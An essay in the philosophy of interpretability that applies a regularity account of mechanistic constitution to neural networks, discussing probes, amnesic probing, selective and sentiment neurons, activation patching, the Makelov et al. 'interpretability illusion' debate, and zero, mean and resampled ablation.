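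Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of a needle that pricks a rat's hippocampus while the rat finds its way through a water maze. The needle changes both the hippocampus's production of spatial maps and the amount of oxygen in a nearby blood vessel. Suppose that the oxygen is not a constituent of map-making and that the intervention is horizontally surgical. Since map-making changed, some constituent on the same level as the oxygen, such as the firing of neurons, must have changed at the same moment. The firing and the oxygen then changed together, so neither caused the other, and the needle must have changed both directly. But a horizontally surgical intervention directly changes only one activity on that level, so the two assumptions contradict each other. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the needle was not surgical, since neuroscientists usually regard the change in oxygen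 as a by-product of the firing.

The same conditions rule out the inert parts of their amplifier. The voltage reaches the working heat sink only through the first transistor, so the heat sink changes later than the amplification does. A hammer blow may smash the detached heat sink and stop the amplification at the same moment, but only if it also directly damages a transistor.

h2 resembles the detached heat sink in this respect. Turning on both inputs directly changes h1 and h2, which are on the same level, so it is not a surgical intervention on either. Switching off h2 changes only one unit, but the signal is unaffected. Switching off h1 also changes only one unit, and it stops the signal. So h1 seems to pass the test and h2 to fail it.

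Failing the test excludes h2 only if every constituent must pass it. Baumgartner and colleagues prove only that passing is sufficient for being a constituent. They are tempted to make it necessary too, but concede that suitable interventions may not exist for every constituent, just as nobody can intervene on the moon alone to study the tides. This problem matters little in a network, because researchers can set any unit to any value.

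The test also handles backups better than some earlier ones. Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* (2018) criticises Felipe Romero's proposal that every intervention on a constituent must change the phenomenon. She objects that a phenomenon can persist when one of its constituents changes, if different arrangements can produce it. In the network with outgoing weights of 1 and 1, switching off either unit alone leaves the signal unchanged, so Romero's proposal would exclude both. Horizontal surgicality requires only one successful intervention, and researchers can perform one by forcing h1 to fire while the inputs are off.

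The definition of constitution now refers to causes, which is a drawback for a regularity theorist. The definition is not circular if a separate theory explains causation, and it is consistent with Baumgartner's objection to Woodward, which concerned the definition of causation. But regularities would then define constitution only indirectly, through a regularity theory of causation.

### Kistler's objections

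Kistler argues that horizontally surgical interventions are conceivable but that the test does not fit real mechanisms. His first objection concerns chains of activities. When a roundworm backs away from a touch, the signal passes along a series of neurons. Kistler holds that an intervention on the whole process must change its first stage, so it can directly change only the first neuron and affects the others through it. The test would therefore work only for the first activity in a chain.

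This seems too strict for a network, where researchers can overwrite h1 halfway through a run without touching the inputs. But the test also requires the changes to be simultaneous. If the phenomenon is the output's firing, it changes after h1 does, so h1 fails the test. If the phenomenon is the whole run from inputs to output, one could say that it changes as soon as h1 falls silent. But h2 is also active during the run, so we need a reason to deny that the phenomenon changes as soon as h2 falls silent. The reason is that h2's activity is not part of the mechanism for the signal, but the test was supposed to establish that.

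Kistler also points out that experimenters trace causal influence by changing one thing and measuring another a little later. They do not look for simultaneous changes. In runs 5 to 7, researchers would likewise overwrite a hidden unit and then wait for the program to calculate the output.

His other main objection is that many parts work in parallel. Several of the worm's neurons respond to a harsh touch at the same time. Even if only one did, it would contain many ion channels (proteins in its membrane), and many of them would change shape together. An intervention that directly changes only one activity at each level would therefore be biologically unrealistic.

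The objection also applies to the toy network. Researchers can change h1 without changing h2, but a computer stores the value of h1 in many bits. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, changing h1 from 1 to 0 flips seven bits. Overwriting h1 therefore directly changes several things at the level of bits, so it is not horizontally surgical.

Baumgartner and colleagues could avoid this problem by applying their third condition only to the level of the part they are testing. Their proof would still work, because the contradiction arises at that level alone. This change would answer the objection about ion channels when researchers test a whole neuron. Researchers would still need a way to change one of several parallel neurons without changing the others, which is much harder in a worm than in a program.

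Krickel's own solution, which she published before the joint paper, does not require simultaneous changes. She divides a phenomenon into stages and looks for causal relations between a part and those stages. For example, a mouse in a maze turns left, the turn affects its hippocampus, and the hippocampus then helps it to find the platform. In the toy network, the arrival of the inputs affects both h1 and h2, but only h1 affects the later stage in which the output fires. The solution therefore correctly excludes h2 as a constituent, for much the same reason as the view that constituents lie causally between input and output. A regularity theorist who adopts it still needs runs like 5 to 7, because without them there is as much reason to count h2 as a cause of the output as there is to count h1.

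## Neurons and encoded information that a network does not use

In the toy network, the outgoing weight of zero showed that the duplicate neuron did nothing. A trained network has too many weights for researchers to read off what each unit contributes, so they often begin with a regularity between an activation inside the network and some property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence. This regularity may hold even if the network does not use the activation.

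### What a probe establishes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. To probe for tense, they run many sentences through the network, record the activations at one layer, and label each sentence as past or present. They fit the probe to some of these examples and test it on others, leaving the network itself unchanged. A linear probe has the form

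prediction = g(W·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers fitted during training, and g turns the result into a label. If the probe labels new sentences correctly, the property is decodable from that layer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes decodability as a coarse, correlational finding that does not show whether a network depends on the information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many equally accurate probes can pick out different directions in activation space, and the network may use only one of them, or none. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond does nothing with it.

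In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe a feature of a network as a correspondence between something inside the network and something outside it, where the network uses that correspondence to carry out a task. A probe tests only whether the correspondence exists.

A probe relates an activation to a property of the input, while constitution relates it to the network's behaviour. But if a network does its task well, its behaviour varies with the relevant property, so an activation that varies with the property also varies with the behaviour. An accurate probe can therefore provide the kind of regularity that a regularity account uses to identify constituents.

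### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether an accurate probe is evidence of what a network relies on, as many researchers once assumed. The networks they tested classify pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither.

For tense, they selected about 70,000 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it is of no use to a network trained only on them. They trained a second network on the same number of pairs from the full collection, where tense does vary, and probed both networks. In one of their four designs, the probe recovered tense with 82.8 per cent accuracy from the first network and 82.9 per cent from the second, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The results were similar when they tested whether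 the subject or the object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that both networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, but it remained above chance and nearly the same for both networks. They also built an artificial task in which the right answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random, and a probe could still detect it at well above chance.

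These results show that accurate probing is poor evidence that a task requires a property, but they don't quite show that the networks didn't use the property. A network trained only on past-tense pairs might still respond differently to a present-tense sentence, even though nothing in its training rewarded this. Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out what it uses.

### Removing a property from the activations

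Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, a language model from Google that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction it used from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction step and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

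Removing anything from the activations may do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives their results, in per cent, for four of the six properties they studied.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Words right before removal | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
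| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing the part of speech reduced prediction accuracy far more than removing random directions did. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the part of speech again and retrained the prediction step, accuracy recovered, which suggests that the missing information had caused the drop. Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, but removing them did not reduce prediction accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the drop in prediction accuracy after removal, though six is a small sample for a correlation.

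The table covers only removal from the last layer, in runs where the word to be predicted was visible in the input, so it does not show that BERT never uses phrase boundaries. When the researchers hid the word, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than removing random directions did. Removing the ends of phrases had its largest effect in the sixth of BERT's twelve layers. Phrase boundaries therefore seem to be unused only in the last layer and only for one phenomenon. A regularity account can accommodate this, because it already defines a constituent relative to a phenomenon and can treat the same information in two layers as two different types.

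### Selective neurons

Researchers can also find a regularity without training a probe, by looking for single neurons that respond mainly to one class of input. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this selectivity in image classifiers with the index

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is a unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The index is 1 if the unit is active for only one class and 0 if it is equally active for all of them.

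They then deleted units by fixing their activity at zero, and measured how much worse the network performed on test images. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, selectivity and the effect of deletion were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.095. In networks that classify small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Many highly selective units made almost no difference when deleted.

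This is good evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, but weaker evidence that any particular selective unit is unused. Morcos and colleagues measured overall performance across all classes, so deleting a unit that matters only for cats would have a small effect. They also point out that a network can copy information from one direction into several others, so deleting one copy may have little effect.

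### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a well-known selective neuron. Radford and colleagues trained a language model with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, solely to predict the next piece of text. One unit tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on this unit classified film reviews with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues suggested that the unit contained almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

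Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training new classifiers with and without the sentiment neuron. On the same collection of film reviews, accuracy was 92.28 per cent with all the neurons, 91.77 per cent without the sentiment neuron, and 91.46 per cent with the sentiment neuron alone. On a collection of shorter texts, removing the neuron improved accuracy slightly, from 91.76 to 91.87 per cent, and most classifiers trained on 100 randomly chosen neurons did better than one trained on the sentiment neuron alone.

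The experiment does not support the conclusion that the neuron is an inert part. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it from the inputs of a newly trained classifier, not from the language model as it ran. The classifier could learn to use other units, so its success shows that those units also carry information about sentiment, but not what the language model uses when it generates text.

Radford and colleagues also tested how the neuron affects generated text. When they fixed it at a positive value, the model generated favourable reviews, and when they fixed it at a negative value, the model generated unfavourable ones, although some of these still contained favourable sentences. The neuron therefore strongly influences the tone of generated text, but a separate classifier can easily work without it, so whether the neuron is a constituent depends on which phenomenon we want to explain.

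### A network that counts objects

Since 2025, several studies have measured decodability and causal influence on the same components. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that components of a single network can have either property without the other. They trained a vision transformer to count the shapes in simple images of one to ten black shapes, and it was correct on every test image. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a set of activations, called a token, for each patch. It also has a CLS token that belongs to no patch, and the final classifier uses this token to produce the answer. At each layer, attention passes information between the tokens.

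Huang and Chang trained probes to recover the number of objects from single tokens. They also patched tokens between runs on two images that differed by one object. For example, they copied the token for an object present in both images from the run with two objects into the run with one.

In the middle layers, copying this token changed the network's answer from one to two, and copying in the other direction changed it from two to one. Probes recovered the count from such tokens poorly in those layers. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from object tokens with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying the tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes recovered the count from the CLS token with about 90 per cent accuracy in the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in the final layers.

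Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still gathering information from the object tokens in the middle layers and has finished by the end. They call this interpretation preliminary, and the evidence comes from 20 pairs of images and a single trained network. But part of the result follows from the network's design, because nothing takes input from the object tokens after the last layer. Any information they still contain at that point is therefore as inert as the duplicate neuron.

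A similar pattern appears in very small networks trained on nested brackets. To predict which bracket should close next, a network has to find the last one that is still open. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, could decode how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the corresponding directions from the activations had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention from a closing bracket to the matching open one lowered accuracy by about 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking a random connection. Further interventions suggested, however, that the information about nesting helps the network direct its attention. As with BERT's phrase boundaries, a network may use information at one stage that it does not use at another.

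### Applying the definition to the counting network

Suppose the phenomenon is the counting network answering "two", and the candidate parts are the object token and the CLS token in the last layer. Neither token affects the other after that layer finishes, so they satisfy Harbecke's rule for testing parts together.

The definition requires strict regularities, and the object token doesn't provide one. The probe is right more than 90 per cent of the time, but it sometimes reads "two" from the token when the network answers something else. The strictness requirement may therefore seem enough to exclude the token.

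A simplified example shows why it is not. Suppose that every image contains one or two objects, and that the probe gives the wrong count exactly when the object whose token it uses lies at the edge of the image, outputting "one" for two objects and "two" for one. (This detail is invented, because Huang and Chang don't report what causes the probe's errors.) Rows 1 to 4 are ordinary runs. In rows 5 and 6, researchers copy in an object token from a one-object image.

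| Row | Objects in image | Object at edge | Token copied in | Object token reads "two" | CLS token reads "two" | Network answers "two" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | two | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | one | no | no | no | no | no |
| 4 | one | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 5 | two | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | one | no | yes | no | no | no |

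In the ordinary runs, the fact that the object token reads "two" is not sufficient for the answer "two", because of row 4. Similarly, the sounding of the Manchester hooters was not sufficient for the Londoners' departure until Mackie added that nothing else had set the hooters off. Here we can add the condition that the object is not at the edge. The two conditions hold together only in row 1, so together they are sufficient for the answer. The combination is also minimal, since row 3 shows that an object away from the edge is not enough by itself.

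The hooters were removed from the list at the next step, because the clock covered a departure that they missed. This step fails here. The object token misses row 2, but another condition covers it, namely that the token does *not* read "two" and the object *is* at the edge. The ordinary runs therefore support two complete lists:

- the CLS token reads "two"
- (the object token reads "two" and the object is not at the edge) or (the object token does not read "two" and the object is at the edge)

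We cannot shorten either list, so the idle object token appears in a minimally necessary disjunction. Each token belongs to a particular patch, so the network contains the same information about position as the edge of the image does. This answers the objection that the overlap clause excludes the second list because the edge is outside the network.

The trick does not depend on the edge, because the image determines both the object token and the answer, so there is always some description of the images on which the two disagree. Adding that description turns even a weak correlation into a strict regularity. A defender of the account could reasonably require that the description not be made up just to fit the errors, but this won't help if the errors have a simple explanation, as they do in the example.

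Patching solves the problem. Row 5 corresponds to Huang and Chang's experiment in the final layers, where the answer remained "two" after they copied in the token from a one-object image. Row 6 is a control that they do not report, though there is little doubt about its outcome. Rows 5 and 6 have the same values for the edge, the copying and the object token but different answers, so no list built from these factors alone can cover row 5 without wrongly covering row 6. Inside the network, only the CLS token distinguishes the two rows. The CLS token also covers rows 1 and 2, which makes the object token redundant.

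### Strict and statistical regularities

If the probe had been right on every image, rows 2 and 4 would not exist, and regularities in the ordinary runs would not be enough to tell the object token from the CLS token, as with h1 and h2 in the toy network. A more accurate probe therefore makes an idle component harder to exclude by regularities alone.

One could instead weaken the definition to require only that a constituent make the phenomenon more probable. The last-layer object token would pass this test, since the answer "two" is far more likely when the token encodes "two". The definition would need a further clause, for example that a constituent must still make a difference to the probability once we know the state of the other components in the same layer. This excludes the object token, because the CLS token already determines the answer. But if the probe never made a mistake, the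 definition again could not distinguish the two tokens, as with a lamp and a relay that never fail.

Correlation can also miss real constituents. Suppose an output unit fires when exactly one of two hidden units fires, and each hidden unit fires half of the time, independently of the other. A probe that predicts the output from either hidden unit alone will do no better than chance, although the output depends on both. The regularity account correctly counts both hidden units as constituents, because neither can be dropped from its list, "(the first unit fires without the second) or (the second fires without the first)".

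Something like this might explain why the middle-layer object tokens influence the count although they carry little readable information about it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports another direction that is influential but hard to read, in Qwen3-VL-8B. Changing the activations along this direction had a far stronger effect than changing them along any of 100 random directions. But the direction distinguished two kinds of task with only 54 per cent accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5 per cent for random directions.

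The opposite worry is that strictness lets in too much. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked these features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 2 features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings.

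Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The probe-only features shifted the probe's reading more than the shared features did, which suggests that much of what the probe picks up has little to do with the answer.

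However, both 6 per cent and 1 per cent are above zero. Under a strict definition, a feature is non-redundant if the answer to even one question depends on it. Some of the randomly chosen features presumably have an effect, though not every feature in a group need have one. The definition may therefore count a large share of the features in a big network as constituents of its answers, even though researchers would call most of them unimportant. A regularity theorist could consistently accept this and say that importance comes in degrees while constitution does not, but the account would then be less useful for picking out the parts that an explanation should mention.

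### When another component compensates

A small effect from deleting a component is weak evidence that the component is unused, because other components may compensate for its loss. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT's later layers could partly recover information removed from earlier ones. When they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, in runs where the word was visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

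Removing a single direction is even less conclusive. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports an experiment in which removing a probe's direction harmed performance more than removing any of 200 comparable random directions, but did not erase the property from the activations. If performance had not suffered, the network might still have been using the remaining information. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) leaves the same uncertainty. It found that a language's grammatical type becomes easier to decode in deeper layers, but it found no small set of neurons whose manipulation selectively disrupts that information. The models may not use this information, or they may spread it over many neurons.

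A regularity account can distinguish some of these possibilities. Suppose that deleting component A leaves the output unchanged because of another component, B. There are at least three ways in which this could happen:

- **A is idle.** B does all the work in ordinary runs. The shortest list is "B", and A is redundant.
- **B is a reserve.** A does the work in ordinary runs, and B becomes active only when A is missing. The shortest list is "A or B", because B is silent in the ordinary runs.
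- **A and B are copies.** Both are active in ordinary runs, and either is enough, like the two hidden units with outgoing weights of 1. The shortest list is again "A or B".

The account is therefore better than a simple deletion test, which would classify A as irrelevant in all three cases. When B is a reserve, the account gives the right answer once researchers record what B does. When A and B are copies, researchers also have to delete B while leaving A in place, or A will look unused.

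This is easy with two components but not with thousands. The language model with the sentiment neuron has 4,096 units, which form about 8.4 million pairs, and information may be spread over many more than two units. Nobody can test all the combinations, so researchers have to guess which components might stand in for one another. If they never think of B, they can see that deleting A leaves the output intact, but they can't explain why.

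## A patched direction that works through a normally inactive path

Switching off one of two duplicate neurons showed which of them the output depended on, but interventions can also make parts that do nothing appear to contribute. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction in activation space can change a network's output as if the network used that direction, even though the direction contributes nothing in normal runs. The patch changes the output by activating a path that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

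To patch along a direction, researchers move the activations of one run along it until they are as far along as those of another run. If v is a vector of length 1, h the activations in the run they change, and h′ the activations in the run they copy from, the patched activations are

h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

### A network that copies a number

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input, a number x. It has three hidden activations, here called a, b and c:

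- a equals x, and its outgoing weight is 0.
- b equals 0 whatever the input, and its outgoing weight is 2.
- c equals x, and its outgoing weight is 1.

The output is 0·a + 2·b + 1·c, which equals x, and only c contributes to it. Makelov and colleagues call direction a *causally disconnected*, because no change to it can affect the output. They call direction b *dormant*, meaning that giving it a value from another normal input barely changes the output, but some other value would change it a lot.

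Patching a alone has no effect because of its zero weight, and patching b alone has no effect because b is 0 in both runs. Now suppose that researchers patch along the direction halfway between a and b, which is v = (1/√2, 1/√2). This replaces the sum a + b with its value from the other run and leaves the difference a − b unchanged. They run the network on 1 and copy from a run on 5:

1. In the run on 1, a is 1 and b is 0, so a + b and a − b are both 1.
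2. In the run on 5, a + b is 5.
3. After the patch, a + b is 5 and a − b is still 1. So a is 3 and b is 2.
4. c is still 1, so the output is 2·2 + 1, which is 5.

The network receives 1 and outputs 5, just as it would if the researchers had patched c. The sum differs between the two runs only because a differs, but the patch spreads this difference over both activations, and b is connected to the output. Makelov and colleagues prove that the effect is proportional to cos α · sin α, where α is the angle between the patched direction and a. The effect is therefore largest at 45 degrees, and a method that searches for the direction with the largest effect will tend to find this mixture of a and b.

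### A middle layer of GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model usually continues with "Mary". Earlier work had found that certain attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to choose the other name. The MLP of layer 8, a block of neurons between these two groups of heads, seemed to contribute very little.

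The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output in the desired way. They trained one direction in the MLP and one in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. A value above 100 per cent means the preference reversed on average.

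| What the researchers patched | Preference removed (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Only the disconnected part | 0 | 0.0 |
| The whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
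| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

The weights determine which part of the MLP's activation space is disconnected. The block has 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of that space affect nothing later. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues had to approximate the disconnected part as whatever three of the later heads cannot read.

The MLP direction behaves like a + b. Its disconnected part has no effect alone, but removing that part eliminates most of the direction's effect. Patching the entire MLP even slightly raises the model's confidence in the right name. The direction in the residual stream, by contrast, keeps nearly all its effect without its disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues think the model really uses it.

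Makelov and colleagues also gave the MLP random weights and trained a direction on the resulting activations. To keep the text coherent, they left the real MLP running and added only the change that the patch made to the random MLP's output. This direction had an even stronger effect than the original. It can't reflect anything the MLP had learned, so its effect seems to depend on the MLP's position between two components that exchange the information. They therefore expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a network.

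Makelov and colleagues found a similar result for factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. Researchers can edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but a successful edit does not necessarily show that the edited layer stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues closely reproduced edits made by ROME, a well-known method, by intervening along a single direction in a range of layers. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edit failed almost completely. This would explain why an earlier study found that ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

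### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue first that good directions also fail the test of removing the disconnected part. In the copying network, c is plainly the activation that matters. But if we treat a, b and c as one block, c has a disconnected part, because raising c by 2 and lowering b by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing this part from c leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that vector from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so c loses 80 per cent of its effect.

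The calculation depends on leaving that vector shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues rescale it, and they expect rescaling to make the apparent illusion larger. Rescaling gives an output of 5, the full effect. The test is still not useful, because the combined direction a + b then also keeps its full effect. The test gives the right answer only if we treat a and b as one component and c as another. Removing the disconnected part of a + b then leaves only b, and patching b does nothing. GPT-2 is also built this way, since its residual stream carries information past the MLP.

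Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiments. The MLP direction changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. They also point out that the preference measure can exaggerate a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half, but the answer stays the same. For the facts in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so each direction may do no more than produce one particular answer.

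The point about single pairs is fair. The point about accuracy is less decisive, because several components in GPT-2 usually contribute to an answer, and Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer reliably. Low accuracy also would not exclude the direction on a strict regularity account, because one answer that depends on the direction is enough for such an account.

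There is a more basic disagreement about what counts as an inactive path. Since 2·b equals (a + b) − (a − b), we can also describe the copying network as having two active paths, one through the sum and one through the difference. In normal runs the sum and the difference both equal x, so they cancel. The patch changes only the sum, so they no longer cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but they consider cancellation implausible in GPT-2 because it would have to occur in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, even one with random weights. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues 2024).

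### Later work on learned directions

High accuracy would not have settled the matter either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions and tested every possible location for the steps of a proposed algorithm. Several incompatible algorithms passed the patching test perfectly, and so did several locations for the same algorithm.

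Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare patching each learned direction with patching the whole state at the same place, which requires no training. They prove that if researchers split a state into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the copying network, patching a + b from 5 into 1 raises the output by 4, patching a − b lowers it by 4, and patching both a and b changes nothing.

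In one of their examples, about the sentiment of film reviews, a direction trained with the usual objective moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match a target effect instead of maximising it. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has too large an effect, since patching it removed 140.7 per cent of the preference, while patching the whole state removed only 123.6 per cent.

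Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that a larger learned effect is not by itself stronger evidence. They do not say who was right about illusions. If patching the whole state doesn't produce an effect, they treat whether that effect is illusory or latent as a question of interpretation. Their comparison with a whole-state patch is a sensible check, but it can't refute the cancelling-paths description, because patching the whole state would also have no effect if the paths cancelled.

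Other researchers try to avoid the problem in advance. The 2025 paper *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* divides activations into parts that are as independent of each other as possible. This would rule out a division into a + b and a − b, because the two are always equal in normal runs.

Researchers can also check afterwards whether a patch has produced an abnormal state. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that abnormal states are common across several kinds of intervention and analysed when they are harmless. A software library, *reward-lens* (2026), measures how far a patched activation lies from those in normal runs, relative to their normal variation. It flags distances above 2 and treats a flagged patch as suspect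 if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. If b normally varied by about 0.1, a value of 2 would be about 20 times its usual variation and would stand out clearly. In high-dimensional activations, though, the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. Without rescaling, an ordinary activation with 64 dimensions would have a distance of about 8, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything.

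### Which runs the regularities cover

A regularity theorist who accepts manipulated runs as extra instances now has to decide which ones to accept. Suppose the phenomenon is the copying network's outputting 5, and its normal inputs are 1 and 5.

| Run | Input | Copied in from run 2 | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | nothing | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
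| 3 | 1 | a and b | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | c | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | the sum a + b | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

If only normal inputs count, we consider only runs 1 and 2. In these runs, the network answers 5 exactly when c is 5, but also exactly when a is 5 and exactly when a + b is 5. This choice excludes b, which never varies, but it includes the disconnected a for the same reason that it included the duplicate neuron.

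Suppose we also allow each component to take any value it has on some normal input, and again treat a and b as one component. This adds runs 3 and 4. In run 3, a is 5 but the answer is 1, and in run 4, a is 1 but the answer is 5. The same is true of a + b, so only c still matches the answer, which is the right result.

If every possible setting counts, run 5 counts too, and there the network answers 5 although c is 1. The list of sufficient conditions must then also include "b is 2 and c is 1", so b is a constituent. This choice still excludes a, because a cannot affect the output under any setting, but it includes every path that could affect the output, even those that no input activates.

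| Runs that count | a (disconnected) | b (dormant) | a + b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs only | counts | excluded | counts | counts |
| Normal values for each component | excluded | excluded | excluded | counts |
| Every possible setting | excluded | counts | counts, if the theorist uses a + b and a − b in place of a and b | counts |

The rule that seems best, allowing normal values for each component, assumes that we already know what the components are. In run 5, the sum a + b has the value 5, which it also has in a normal run, so a theorist who took the sum and the difference as the components would have to accept run 5. Makelov and colleagues admit that their argument depends on treating heads and MLPs as meaningful units, and defend this because researchers have found that heads and MLPs do different kinds of work. That defence is reasonable in practice but awkward for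 a regularity account, because the choice of units comes before any regularities and partly determines what they show.

Requiring the whole state to be one the network can reach doesn't help. Wu and colleagues describe the set of states that some input produces, which in the copying network is the line where b is 0 and a equals c. They write that patching stays on this set by construction. Patching does copy values from states in the set, but the resulting states need not belong to it, since a and c differ in runs 3, 4 and 5. Excluding all states off the line would leave only the normal runs, and a would again be as good a candidate as c.

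### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Choosing between zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling (using a value from another input) also means choosing which runs to use. Here are the copying network's outputs on the input 5 if the inputs 1 and 5 are equally common and the resampled value comes from a run on 1.

| Part ablated | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, or both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
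| a + b, with a − b unchanged | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 3 | 1 |

All three methods give the same result for a + b as for c, so changing the method does not expose the combined direction. The methods do give different results for other inert parts.

Suppose b were always 3 instead of 0, and the output unit subtracted 6 to compensate. The network would still copy its input. Setting b to zero would change the output from 5 to −1, so b would look like a working part. But replacing b with its average or its value from another run would change nothing, because b is always 3. Zero ablation therefore picks out parts that never vary but that other parts rely on, like the bottom bracket of the bicycle. Such a part arguably belongs to the mechanism, but it does not help explain why the network gives one answer rather than another.

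Mean ablation causes a different problem because it sets a to its average, 3, which a never equals on a normal input. A further neuron connected to the output might fire only when a is between 2 and 4. It would stay silent in every normal run and when a is set to 0 or 1, but it would fire when a is set to its average. A researcher using mean ablation would then attribute to both a and this neuron an effect that neither has in normal operation.

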